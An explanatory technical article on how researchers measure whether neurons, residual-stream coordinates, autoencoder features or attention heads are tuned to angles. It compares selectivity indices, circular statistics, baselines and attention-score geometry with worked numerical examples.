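# Measuring whether attention heads or neurons encode angles: selectivity metrics and their interpretation

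## What it means to say that a unit encodes an angle

An artificial neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output. Some activations change in a regular way with an angle in the input, such as the tilt of a line, a compass heading, or the position of a day in the week. To find them, researchers show the network the same thing at many angles and record how each activation responds. They then summarize each activation's responses as a selectivity score, which is high when the response concentrates on a narrow range of angles and low when every angle produces about the same response. Researchers often conclude from a high score that a neuron or an attention head "encodes" the angle. "Encodes" can mean several different things, and a selectivity score is much stronger evidence for some of them than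 for others.

A unit is any single quantity in a network whose response researchers measure, such as a neuron, one coordinate of a vector, a feature that a second network has learned to extract, or a number taken from an attention head. A unit's tuning curve plots its average response against a variable, here the angle. The angle at the curve's peak is the unit's preferred angle.

### Tuning curves and where they come from

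The method comes from the study of animal brains. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, shone spots and slits of light into the eyes of anaesthetised cats while recording from single cells in the visual cortex. One cell responded weakly to a small round spot and not at all to a large one, but strongly to an upright slit 1° wide and 8° long. The same slit laid flat had no effect, and as it was turned back towards the vertical, the response returned and rose quickly to its maximum. This happened because of the layout of the cell's receptive field, the patch of retina from which light could influence it. Light on a narrow upright strip excited the cell, and light on either side of the strip inhibited it. An upright slit fills the strip and misses the inhibitory areas, whereas a flat one covers a little of the strip and much of the inhibitory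 areas. The cell is therefore tuned to orientation because its response depends on how well a stimulus matches this layout, and it doesn't need to calculate an angle.

Three decades later Taube, Muller and Ranck (1990), in *Head-Direction Cells Recorded from the Postsubiculum in Freely Moving Rats. I*, applied the same idea to heading. Their rats searched for food pellets in a cylinder while a camera tracked two lights on each rat's head. A rat does not face every way equally often, so they divided the number of spikes in each narrow range of headings by the time the rat had spent facing that way. Of 239 cells, 61 fired rapidly only when the head pointed in a particular direction. In the 24 cells analysed closely, firing usually rose above its resting level over a range of about 90°, and the preferred headings were spread evenly around the circle. *Neural tuning and representational geometry*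 (2021) explains, for orientation, that such a spread allows the population as a whole to encode any value, which no single cell with one peak can do.

The procedure is much the same for artificial networks, with the advantage that the experimenter controls every input. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, studied vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches. They used images of soft-edged stripes at 36 orientations, each with five stripe widths and four positions of the light and dark bands. For each unit, they combined the responses across the four positions so that it would not look tuned merely because a bright band fell in the right place. The unit's tuning curve is the set of 36 combined responses, one per orientation, at the stripe width where the unit was most selective.

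### Averages on a circle

A heading is a circular variable, meaning that it returns to its start, and ordinary averages do not work for it. The headings 2° and 358° are only 4° apart, yet their arithmetic mean is 180°, due south. We can instead treat each heading as an arrow of length one, average the arrows, and take the direction of the result. The east and west parts of these two arrows cancel, so their average points to 0°, due north. The average arrow's length is close to one when the headings agree and shrinks to zero when they cancel. One common selectivity score relies on this property.

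A line looks the same after a 180° turn, so its orientation has a period of 180°, and averaging orientations requires doubling the angles first. Lines at 10° and 170° are only 20° apart and both nearly horizontal, but arrows drawn at those angles average to 90°, which is vertical. Doubling the angles gives 20° and 340°, whose average direction is 0°, and halving that gives a horizontal line.

### Three things called angles

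The literature uses "angle" in three senses. The first is a property of the input, such as the tilt of a line, a heading, or the rotation of an object. The second is the phase of a cyclic quantity, which is an angle by convention. Days of the week, for example, have no direction in space, but they recur, so they can be placed at equal intervals around a circle, about 51.4° apart. With Monday at 0°, Thursday falls at about 154°.

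The geometric angle between two activation vectors measures how similar two internal states of the network are, and it exists whether or not the input contains an angle. Mohan and colleagues, for example, relate it to an input angle by taking pairs of striped images and correlating the difference in orientation with one minus the cosine of the angle between the corresponding activation vectors. The two angles need not be the same size. Suppose a vector's three coordinates are the constant 10, the cosine of a heading and the sine of that heading. Opposite headings then produce vectors only about 11° apart, although the last two coordinates determine the heading exactly. Selectivity scores for angles concern the input angle or the phase rather than this geometric angle.

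### What can serve as a unit in a transformer

Much of the research concerns transformers, the architecture behind language models and many image models. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are fragments of words or patches of an image, and keeps one vector for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a residual stream. It starts as the token's initial vector, and every layer adds its output to it. Earlier layers pass information to later ones through the stream, which does no processing itself.

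Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which work on each token separately. Each neuron in an MLP layer computes a weighted sum of the residual stream's coordinates and passes it through a nonlinear function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is a single number, called the neuron's activation. The layer multiplies this number by the neuron's own fixed vector and adds the product to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses the word "neuron" only for values that come directly out of such a nonlinear function.

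An attention layer moves information between tokens using several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes an attention pattern, which is a set of weights, summing to one, over the tokens it can draw from. The head uses these weights to average vectors derived from those tokens. Its output is a linear transformation of this average, which it adds to the residual stream. The attention pattern determines which tokens the information comes from, and separate matrices determine what information the head moves.

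A head therefore has no single activation, so measuring its tuning curve requires first choosing a scalar to plot. *I Walk the Line* (2026), a study of how vision transformers detect continuous curves, used attention weights. In certain heads, attention between a patch and its neighbours peaked when the piece of curve in the patch lined up with the pieces beside it, and declined steadily as the patch moved out of line. This gives a bell-shaped tuning curve for the attention weights, but it doesn't show what those heads add to the residual stream.

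The choice of unit matters because some of these numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. We can rotate a transformer's residual stream by multiplying every matrix that writes to it by a rotation and every matrix that reads from it by the reverse rotation. The two rotations cancel, so the network computes what it did before, but each coordinate of the stream is now a mixture of the old ones. For example, if one coordinate held the cosine of a heading and another held the sine, their tuning curves peaked at 0° and 90°. Rotating the axes of that plane by 30° moves the peaks to 30° and 120° without changing what the network computes.

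MLP neurons do not allow this, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. Suppose two neurons have weighted sums of 1 and −1, and the function replaces negative numbers with zero. Their activations are 1 and 0. If we instead rotate the pair of sums by 45°, apply the function, and rotate back, we get 1 and −1, so the rotation has changed the computation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. They argue that it makes sense to ask what an individual neuron means only where such a basis exists, and add that even then the answer may not be clean.

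Training makes some axes of the residual stream special, even though in theory they are arbitrary. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that in a model with 200 million parameters, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that reached extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, large values should be spread thinly over all the coordinates. Rotating a version of the model barely changed its performance, so the model could work without those axes. Elhage et al. tentatively attributed the special axes to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each parameter. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, since the special axes did not appear when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam.

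The trained axes of language models seem to carry a little meaning. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared 12 models. For each coordinate of one model, they found the best-correlated coordinate of another, then checked the match on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but the original axes matched better in every comparison. A rotation chosen to maximise the match did much better than either. The paper also cites earlier work on convolutional vision networks, where the original axes come much closer to the best achievable ones. A selectivity score for one residual-stream coordinate is therefore weak evidence about that coordinate in particular until it is compared with scores for randomly rotated axes.

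Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrates this in a tiny network that fits five rarely active features into two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon. In a network with superposition, a neuron tuned to an angle may also respond to many other things, and an experiment that varies only the angle will not reveal them.

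This is why researchers are interested in sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that expands an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and then rebuilds the original vector from that list. Researchers hope that each number, or feature, stands for one thing, and Mohan and colleagues use features as their main units for this reason. However, the reconstruction is imperfect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which activations in GPT-4 were replaced with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then performed like one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Angles pose a further difficulty, because each feature corresponds to a single direction and a circle needs two dimensions. An autoencoder may therefore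 split one circular representation into several features that each cover an arc.

### Four claims about one neuron

A hypothetical network receives a picture of a compass dial, with north at the top and a red arrow showing the heading, and names the heading as one of eight compass points. One of its neurons is active when the arrow points east and inactive otherwise. Someone reports that this neuron encodes the heading.

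In the weakest sense, a neuron encodes an angle if its response varies with that angle. A tuning curve with a peak at east shows this variation for the pictures in the experiment, and a selectivity score quantifies it.

A stronger claim is that the heading is decodable, meaning that a separately trained decoder could recover it from the activations. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) defines sensitivity as the information that a response carries about a feature, divided by the total uncertainty about that feature. Zero means the response is uninformative, and one means that the feature can be inferred from it without error. If the eight headings are equally common, the uncertainty is 3 bits. The east neuron's tuning is about as sharp as it could be, but it supplies only 0.54 bits, a sensitivity of 0.18, because when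 it is silent the heading could be any of the other seven. Conversely, a neuron with a distinct response level for each heading, assigned in no order, would have a sensitivity of 1 even though its tuning curve would look like noise. So neither selectivity nor decodability guarantees the other. A group of neurons with different preferred headings may also identify the heading exactly, even if none of them does so alone.

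Neither claim rules out that the neuron follows something else that happens to change with the heading. Pohl and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which all the ripe apples are red and all the unripe ones are green. A response to colour would then look like a response to ripeness, and only ripe green apples could separate the two. In the compass network, the neuron might respond to red pixels at the right-hand edge of the picture. Moving the dial or repainting the arrow would test that. Turning the whole dial, so that north is no longer at the top, would test whether the neuron follows the heading or the arrow's direction in the picture. If it still responds when the arrow points to the right, it follows the arrow's direction in the picture.

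Taube and colleagues had to answer the same question about cells in their rats. If a cell fired whenever the rat faced a particular landmark, its preferred directions in different parts of the cylinder would converge on that landmark. They found that the preferred directions were parallel throughout the cylinder and that the rat's location had little effect on firing. In their companion paper, *Head-direction cells recorded from the postsubiculum in freely moving rats. II* (1990), they also altered the surroundings. Checks like these cover only the alternatives that somebody thought to include.

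The remaining claim is that the network uses the heading held in this neuron. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) calls the equivalent property in brains functionality, meaning that the response must cause behaviour. This claim can be false even when the others are true. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a brain area that carries information about a feature because it picks up activity from its neighbours, but plays no part in processing that feature. The claim can also be true when some of the others are false, because a network could base its answers on red pixels at the edge of the picture and do well as long as the dial never moved. Showing that the network uses the heading requires an intervention. If the arrow points north and an experimenter sets the relevant activations to the values they take for east, the network should answer "east". A drop in accuracy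 alone would show that those activations affect the output, but not that the network uses them as a heading.

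## How selectivity is calculated from a tuning curve

Suppose a researcher shows a network lines at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, and one unit gives average responses of 10, 6, 2 and 6. The unit responds most to the 0° line and least to the perpendicular line at 90°. Common ways of turning these four numbers into a selectivity score give results from 0.33 to 5.

Some of these scores also share a name. *pyRMV* (Dictus, Subert and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for checking models of the mouse visual cortex against recordings, describes this problem for orientation selectivity indices. Published indices use different formulas, stimuli and measures of activity, and some researchers first subtract a baseline such as the neuron's spontaneous activity.

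### Scores from two angles

The simplest score is the selectivity ratio, which is the preferred response P divided by a baseline response Q. For orientation tuning, Q is often the response at right angles to the preferred orientation. Here, P/Q = 10/2 = 5. The ratio has no upper limit and becomes unstable as Q approaches zero. With P at 10, the ratio is 100 if Q is 0.1 and 1,000 if Q is 0.01, although plots of the two tuning curves would look the same.

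The two-point orientation selectivity index (OSI) divides the difference between the two responses by their sum:

OSI = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

For the example this is 8/12, or 0.67. The index stays between 0 and 1 as long as no response is negative. Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, use a similar measure, the orientation index (P − Q)/P, which is 0.8 here. They warn that other papers report Q/P, which is 0.2. If both responses are positive, each of these numbers determines the others. For example, a ratio P/Q of s corresponds to an OSI of (s − 1)/(s + 1). The scores therefore rank units in the same order, except that Q/P reverses it, but a 0.8 in one paper and a 0.67 in another may describe identical units.

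For a moving bar or a heading, selectivity can also be measured against the direction opposite to the preferred one. If N is the response in that opposite direction, the direction index is (P − N)/P, and the direction selectivity index (DSI) is (P − N)/(P + N). For example, a unit that responds with 10, 2, 6 and 2 to bars moving towards 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° has a direction index of 0.4 and a DSI of 0.25. It responds much more strongly to one bar orientation than to the other, but only moderately more strongly to movement towards 0° than towards 180°.

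All of these scores use only the angles that the experimenter tested. Suppose the first unit's tuning curve is a smooth wave, and its peak moves from 0° to 22.5°, halfway between two tested orientations. The measured responses become 8.8, 8.8, 3.2 and 3.2. The ratio drops from 5 to 2.8 and the OSI from 0.67 to 0.47, though the unit is as selective as before. Mazurek and colleagues regard this as the key flaw of such indices, since the true preferred angle will usually lie between tested ones.

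### Scores from the whole curve

The resultant vector length uses every response. At each tested angle we draw an arrow as long as the response, add the arrows together, and divide the length of the sum by the total response. For orientation, the arrows go at twice the angle:

C = Σ r(θ) cos 2θ and S = Σ r(θ) sin 2θ

L = √(C² + S²) / Σ r(θ)

Here r(θ) is the response at angle θ, and the sums run over the tested angles. In the example, the doubled angles are 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The two responses of 6 cancel, and the 10 and the 2 partly cancel to leave 8. Dividing 8 by 24, the sum of the responses, gives a length of 0.33. Circular variance is one minus this length, or 0.67, so a low circular variance means high selectivity. Moving the peak to 22.5° leaves both values unchanged.

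Without the doubling, the arrows for 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° would all lie in one half of the circle and could not cancel. A unit that responded equally to all four orientations would score 0.65 instead of zero. In general, the multiplier is 360° divided by the period, so a heading, which has a period of 360°, needs no doubling. The tested angles must also be evenly spaced, or a flat tuning curve will score above zero.

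With moving stimuli, researchers can calculate both versions from the same responses. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) does this for a network trained to predict activity in the mouse visual cortex, and its formulas for OSI and DSI differ only in whether they double the angle. For the moving-bar unit above, the doubled version gives 0.6 and the undoubled version gives 0.2. *Manifolds and Modules* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2025) examines the same network but uses a two-point formula for the OSI. Readers comparing "OSI" values across papers need to check which formula produced them.

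Ringach, Shapley and Hawken (2002), in *Orientation Selectivity in Macaque V1*, give a more intuitive reading of the vector length. Fit the tuning curve with a cosine wave,

r(θ) = M + B cos 2(θ − θ₀)

where M is the mean response, B the size of the wave and θ₀ the preferred orientation. The vector length is then B/2M. In the example M is 6 and B is 4, which again gives 0.33. So the vector length measures how large the modulation is relative to the mean response. For a curve that really is a cosine wave, the two-point OSI at the true peak is B/M, exactly twice the vector length. Such a curve cannot have a length above 0.5 without going below zero, and only narrower peaks score higher.

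For this reason, the vector length depends on both the depth and the width of the tuning. Responses of 10, 5, 0, 5 and of 10, 0, 0, 0 both have a two-point OSI of 1, because neither unit responds at right angles to its preferred orientation, but their vector lengths are 0.5 and 1. A length of 1 requires a response at only one tested angle, which is rare in a finely sampled curve, so even very selective units usually score well below 1.

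### Width, and why scores disagree

Researchers who want the width alone usually fit a smooth peak to the tuning curve. A common choice is the von Mises function, a bell-shaped curve for circular variables. Mohan and colleagues use this form:

r(θ) = b + A exp(κ[cos 2(θ − θ₀) − 1])

The floor is b, the height of the peak above it is A, and κ sets how concentrated the peak is. The response has fallen to halfway between the peak and b when the exponential equals one half. Solving for the angle gives the half-width at half-maximum:

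half-width = ½ arccos(1 − ln 2 / κ)

A κ of 2 gives a half-width of 24.6°, and a κ of 5 gives 15.3°. Mohan and colleagues state that the formula holds for κ of at least ln 2, about 0.69, and assign a half-width of 90° below that. But the formula has a solution down to half that value, about 0.35. The half-width at κ = ln 2 is 45°, so their rule, applied as written, would record every half-width between 45° and 90° as 90°. They describe such broad units as rare.

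The von Mises function has four adjustable parameters, so it can pass exactly through many sets of four responses, and a good fit to so few points means little. Mazurek and colleagues fit a similar curve, the Gaussian, and found that standard fitting software often gave poor results. They therefore required the width to be at least half the spacing between tested angles, started the search from five different widths, and kept the fit with the smallest error.

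Width and vector length can rank two units in opposite orders. Suppose one unit has a κ of 5 and a floor equal to half the peak's height above that floor, while a second has a κ of 2 and a floor of zero. The first unit's peak is narrower, with a half-width of 15° compared with 25° for the second. But its vector length is only 0.24, compared with 0.70, because it responds substantially at every orientation. Its response at the preferred orientation is three times its response at right angles to it, while the second unit's ratio is about 55.

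Ringach and colleagues showed that this happens often. They recorded 308 neurons in the primary visual cortex of macaque monkeys and compared circular variance with bandwidth, defined as the half-width at which the response falls to 71% of its peak. Among neurons with bandwidths below 40°, circular variance ranged from 0 to about 0.8. Pairs of neurons with nearly the same peak differed greatly in circular variance because one of them also responded to lines far from its preferred orientation. Bandwidth is a local measure that depends only on the curve near its peak, whereas circular variance is a global measure that depends on the whole curve.

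Even two global scores can disagree. In the same recordings, nearly all neurons with a circular variance below 0.5 had a Q/P ratio close to zero. Those neurons would have almost the same selectivity on a two-point score, but circular variance still separated the narrowly tuned ones from the broader ones. Which units are the most selective in a layer may therefore depend on the score.

### Tuning with more than one peak

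A unit with responses of 10, 0, 10 and 0 at the four orientations reliably separates upright and flat lines from diagonal ones, but its vector length and two-point OSI are both zero. The two large responses cancel in the vector sum because they sit at opposite points of the doubled circle. The OSI is zero because the response at right angles to the preferred orientation equals the preferred response. Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, saw the same problem in simulated agents that had learned to find a hidden platform. One unit's activity rose and fell several times as the agent's heading went round the circle, but its score was low because vector length measures tuning to a single preferred direction.

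One remedy is to ask how much of the variation in the curve a sine and a cosine can explain. For orientation, the fit is

r(θ) = M + a cos 2θ + c sin 2θ

and the variance explained, R², is one minus the squared error of the fit divided by the squared variation of the responses around their mean. The responses 10, 6, 2, 6 lie exactly on such a wave, so R² is 1. At this base frequency, though, R² is still zero for 10, 0, 10, 0. The two-peaked pattern appears only after adding terms at the next frequency, cos 4θ and sin 4θ, which fit it perfectly.

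Each added frequency makes a good fit more likely by chance. With four tested orientations, a constant and two frequencies can reproduce any set of responses exactly. Researchers therefore need many more angles than fitted terms, and should either choose the frequencies in advance or test the fit on held-out responses. R² also differs from selectivity in the ordinary sense. A unit with responses 10, 0, 0, 0 has the highest possible vector length, but its R² at the base frequency is only 0.67, because a cosine wave can't match a single sharp peak.

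Researchers can also measure variance explained with other curves. *TAVAE* (2026) examines a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a set of internal variables and rebuilds the images from them. A variable counts as orientation-selective if a von Mises curve has an R² at least 0.5 higher than that of a constant. The best constant has an R² of zero by definition, so the von Mises curve must explain at least half the variance. Of 1,799 variables, 1,415 met this criterion. The criterion doesn't measure how large a variable's modulation is, and a variable with two equal peaks could fail it.

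Mutual information makes no assumption about the shape of the curve. It measures how much a response reduces uncertainty about the angle:

I = Σ p(θ, r) log₂ [p(θ, r) / (p(θ) p(r))]

where p(θ, r) is the probability of angle θ and response r occurring together. Four equally common orientations carry 2 bits of uncertainty. In the worked example, a response of 10 identifies 0° and a response of 2 identifies 90°, but a response of 6 leaves two candidates, so the unit supplies 1.5 bits. The two-peaked unit supplies 1 bit. Dividing by the 2 bits available gives the sensitivity that Pohl and colleagues define, 0.75 and 0.5 respectively.

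These figures assume that each orientation always produces exactly the same response. Artificial networks are usually deterministic, so even tiny differences between responses can yield the maximum information. If four presentations differ only in orientation and the responses are 5.001, 5.002, 5.003 and 5.004, the calculation gives the full 2 bits. A meaningful estimate needs variation in other properties of the image, such as position, contrast or stripe width. Suppose such changes shift each response in the worked example by −4, 0 or +4 with equal probability. The responses to neighbouring orientations now overlap, and the information drops from 1.5 bits to 0.54. Estimates from few samples also tend to be too high, which is one of several ways chance inflates these scores.

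### The baseline is a choice

The table gives the scores for the worked example, for the same curve shifted up or down, and for the two-peaked unit. R² is given at the base frequency, and the information is calculated assuming no other variation.

| Responses at 0°, 45°, 90°, 135° | Ratio | Two-point OSI | Vector length | R² | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 2, 6 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.5 |
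| 110, 106, 102, 106 (100 added) | 1.08 | 0.038 | 0.019 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 8, 4, 0, 4 (minimum subtracted) | undefined | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4, 0, −4, 0 (mean subtracted) | −1 | undefined | undefined | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10, 0, 10, 0 (two peaks) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The curves in the first four rows differ only by an added constant, but their vector lengths range from 0.019 to 0.5. Bandwidth as Ringach and colleagues define it also depends on this constant. It is about 37° for the first curve, but after adding 100 the response never falls to 71% of its peak, so by their convention the bandwidth becomes 180°. The half-width from a von Mises fit doesn't depend on the constant because it is measured from the fitted floor.

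A firing rate has an obvious zero point, no spikes, but neuroscientists disagree about whether to subtract the neuron's firing rate during a blank screen. Ringach and colleagues did not subtract it, because they wanted to measure how strongly orientation modulates the response rather than how far the response differs from resting activity. In 146 of their 308 neurons, lines at right angles to the preferred orientation pushed firing below the resting rate, so subtracting that rate would have made Q negative and the orientation index (P − Q)/P greater than 1.

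Activations in a network often have no natural zero. A coordinate of the residual stream can take either sign, and a neuron with the smooth GELU nonlinearity, common in transformers, can go slightly below zero. The next layer usually adds its own constants, so it can cancel a constant 100 in its input. The first two rows of the table can therefore carry the same signal to that layer, which is a good reason not to treat the vector length of 0.019 as proof that the unit is unimportant.

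Negative values can make the formulas fail. If P is 10, the two-point OSI is 19 when Q is −9 but −21 when Q is −11, although the two units behave almost identically. Researchers therefore have to choose a new zero point before calculating selectivity, usually by subtracting the lowest response in the curve from every response.

Subtracting the minimum keeps the vector length between 0 and 1, but it discards the original baseline, so a high score then reflects the shape of the modulation and not its size. Every cosine-shaped curve scores exactly 0.5, whether its response ranges from 2 to 10 or from 1,000 to 1,000.001. Other shapes can score higher even when the modulation is tiny. For example, responses of 100, 100.01, 100 and 100 become 0, 0.01, 0 and 0, which gives a score of 1. The two-point OSI is also 1 whenever the lowest response occurs 90° from the preferred angle.

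The sign of an activation can also affect measured selectivity. We can reverse the sign of every residual-stream coordinate without changing the network's output, just as we can rotate the axes. But a coordinate with responses 8, 0, 0, 0 then has −8, 0, 0, 0, and subtracting the minimum gives 0, 8, 8, 8. Its vector length falls from 1 to 0.33, and its apparent preference moves from 0° to 90°.

### How recent studies prepare the curve

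Recent studies of networks handle negative values in different ways. Mohan and colleagues combine each unit's responses to different positions of the stripes by squaring them, averaging, and taking the square root, so the result cannot be negative. They then subtract the minimum, giving as their reason that activations may be negative. This only lowers the curve to a minimum of zero, so their scores should be read as measures of the curve's shape.

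Liu and Borisyuk instead subtract the mean, calculate separate resultant lengths for the positive and negative deviations, and average the two. This treats a unit that falls silent in one direction much like a unit that becomes active in one direction, which seems reasonable for a network. Subtracting the mean still removes the baseline. If each half is divided by its total deviation, as in the usual formula, every cosine-shaped curve scores 0.79, compared with 0.5 when the minimum is subtracted.

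If a unit's range is known, the bottom of that range can serve as zero. *A Bayes-Markov Neuromorphic Model of Cortical Orientation Selectivity* (2026) describes a model whose states lie between −1 and +1 and rescales them to run from 0 to 1 before calculating the two-point OSI. Without rescaling, responses of 0.2 and −0.2 would have an undefined index. A linear rescaling changes them to 0.6 and 0.4, which gives an index of 0.2. Unlike subtracting each unit's own minimum, this applies the same zero to every unit, so a small modulation still gets a small score. Bertram and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator of their two-point formula, which prevents division by zero when a unit is silent but does not help when a positive and a negative response nearly cancel.

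Averaging responses over phase, the position of the stripes, can also hide a unit's tuning. For example, a unit that adds up its inputs with fixed weights might respond with 4, 0, −4 and 0 as the stripes move through four positions. The average is zero at every orientation, so the tuning disappears completely. For these four responses, the root mean square that Mohan and colleagues use is 2.8, and the maximum is 4.

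*Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues, 2023) takes the maximum response over phases. Its units are learned image patterns, and a unit's response is the sum of the stripes' brightness values weighted by its pattern. Averaging fails for such units because their responses at different phases cancel. *TAVAE* averages over phases instead. Most of its variables passed the selectivity test, so their responses cannot have cancelled, but the method could still miss variables whose responses do.

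Researchers must also choose the spatial frequency, which is how finely spaced the stripes are. Rentzeperis and colleagues find the grating that produces a unit's strongest response and measure the tuning curve at that grating's frequency. When preparing their data, Bertram and colleagues keep either the medium or the high frequencies, whichever produce larger responses, but each unit's final OSI is its highest for any type of stimulus. Mohan and colleagues choose the frequency at which the unit's OSI is highest.

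These rules can select different curves. Suppose a unit's responses at four orientations are 10, 6, 2 and 6 for broad stripes, and 0.02, 0, 0 and 0 for fine stripes. Choosing the strongest response selects the broad stripes, which give a vector length of 0.33. Choosing the highest OSI selects the fine stripes, which give a vector length of 1, although the peak response is 500 times smaller. Both rules are valid, but the first describes the unit's tuning when it is most active, and the second describes the most selective behaviour it can show. Choosing the best of several frequencies also raises the score of an untuned unit, so a significance test has to account for that choice.

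### Choosing and reporting a score

Mazurek and colleagues recommend using the vector length to measure the amount of selectivity and a fitted curve to estimate the preferred angle and the width. Their advice is sound for units with a meaningful zero and a single peak, the case they studied. The ratio and the two-point OSI measure only how strongly the unit distinguishes its preferred angle from one particular alternative, so they are useful when that alternative matters for the task, but less useful as general measures of tuning.

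For units with an arbitrary baseline, variance explained is safer because adding a constant does not change it. It shows whether the response follows the angle at a given frequency, including frequencies that produce several peaks. Mutual information is the appropriate measure of how well the response identifies the angle, whatever the pattern, provided that the images also vary in ways other than angle. Both scores can be high even when the modulation is tiny, so the size of the modulation should be reported with them.

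An OSI is therefore hard to interpret on its own. A useful report includes the formula, the tested angles, the treatment of phase and the rule for choosing the frequency. It also gives the mean response and the difference between the highest and lowest responses, ideally compared with how much the same unit varies over ordinary inputs. For the second row of the table, it would give a mean of 106 and a difference of 8 alongside the vector length of 0.019, or 0.5 after subtracting the minimum. A difference of 8 is large for a unit that normally varies by 2, but if the unit normally varies by 500, the angle accounts for very little of its activity. The report should also plot the full tuning curve for at least some units, since a single score can't show a second peak or a high minimum.

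## How selectivity is measured for attention heads

An attention head has no single activation, so researchers can measure its selectivity from its query-key scores, its attention weights, or its output vector.

### Attention scores, weights and outputs

At each token, a head multiplies the residual stream by three matrices to obtain a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The attention score z(s) for the token at position s is the dot product of its key with the query of the token that is collecting information, usually divided by √d, where d is the number of coordinates in each vector. The softmax function turns these scores into the head's attention weights:

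w(s) = exp z(s) / Σ exp z(u)

The sum runs over all positions the head can attend to. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, and its output matrix then transforms the result.

A head's output can be tuned to an angle even when its attention scores and weights don't vary with that angle. Suppose one token holds a heading θ, its value vector is (cos θ, sin θ), and the head always gives that token a weight of 1. As θ changes, the output moves around a circle, but the attention pattern and the length of the output stay the same, so plotting either against θ wouldn't show the tuning. To see it, a researcher has to project the output onto a fixed direction, which gives a curve that peaks at the angle that direction represents.

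An attention weight can also be tuned to an angle when neither the token's own attention score nor the head's output is. Suppose a head divides its attention between tokens A and B. A's score is always 2, while B's rises from −2 to 2 as the heading changes, so A's weight falls from 0.98 to 0.5. If the two tokens have identical value vectors, the output doesn't change. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) notes this competition between tokens as a limitation of its method, which splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. Explaining the score for one token may not explain why the head attends to it rather than to another.

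Finally, the scores can be tuned to heading without affecting the attention weights or anything downstream. If the heading θ adds 3 cos θ to every token's score, it multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels when the softmax normalizes.

The attention weight is the right quantity for claims about which tokens a head attends to, but the head's output matters for claims about what it passes on. Kamath and colleagues combine the two to measure how much a head carries from a feature at one token to a feature at another. They multiply the attention weight by the source feature's effect through the value and output matrices, so the product is zero if the head does not attend to the source token or if its matrices discard the feature.

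### Heads tuned to a difference between angles

Because an attention score depends on two tokens, it can depend on two angles. Suppose the query token holds an angle α and the key token holds an angle β, each as a cosine and a sine. The head's matrices can scale these pairs and rotate one relative to the other by an offset δ, which gives

q = A (cos(α + δ), sin(α + δ)) and k = B (cos β, sin β)

The dot product is

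q · k = AB [cos(α + δ) cos β + sin(α + δ) sin β] = AB cos(β − α − δ)

Writing M for AB/√d, the attention score is

z = M cos(β − α − δ)

The score is highest when the key's angle exceeds the query's angle by δ. If δ is 90°, the score peaks at a key angle of 90° for a query at 0°, and at 180° for a query at 90°. Averaging the score over evenly spaced query angles gives zero at every key angle, so the head shows no selectivity for the key's absolute angle. Rotating the whole scene changes α and β equally and leaves the score unchanged. But an experiment that kept the query at 0° would produce a clean tuning curve that peaks at 90°, and the head would look like a detector for that heading.

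Varying the query's and key's angles independently and plotting the response on a grid shows whether a head is tuned to the difference between the angles or to the key's angle alone. Tuning to the difference produces diagonal stripes, while tuning to the key's angle alone produces stripes parallel to the query axis. The heads in *I Walk the Line* depend on this kind of relation between angles, since their attention peaks when neighbouring pieces of a curve line up. Some heads in language models similarly compare character counts by rotating one curve that represents counts relative to another.

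The formula assumes that the matrices only scale and rotate the pairs. In general, the score for two such pairs is a weighted sum of the four products of cos α or sin α with cos β or sin β, which simplifies to

z = M cos(β − α − δ) + M′ cos(β + α − δ′)

The M′ term raises the score most for pairs of angles with a particular sum. If the query also has a constant part, the score can include a term that depends on β alone. Researchers therefore have to test whether a head is tuned to the difference between the angles, even when both tokens encode their angles on a circle.

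Softmax changes the shape of the tuning. When M′ is zero, the weight on a key is proportional to exp(M cos(β − α − δ)), which is the von Mises curve with κ equal to M and no floor. For keys spread evenly around the circle, the attention weights have a vector length of 0.45 when M is 1 and 0.89 when M is 5. Making the query vector five times longer can alone produce this increase, without making the query encode its angle more precisely. Sharply tuned attention is therefore poor evidence that a network stores an angle precisely.

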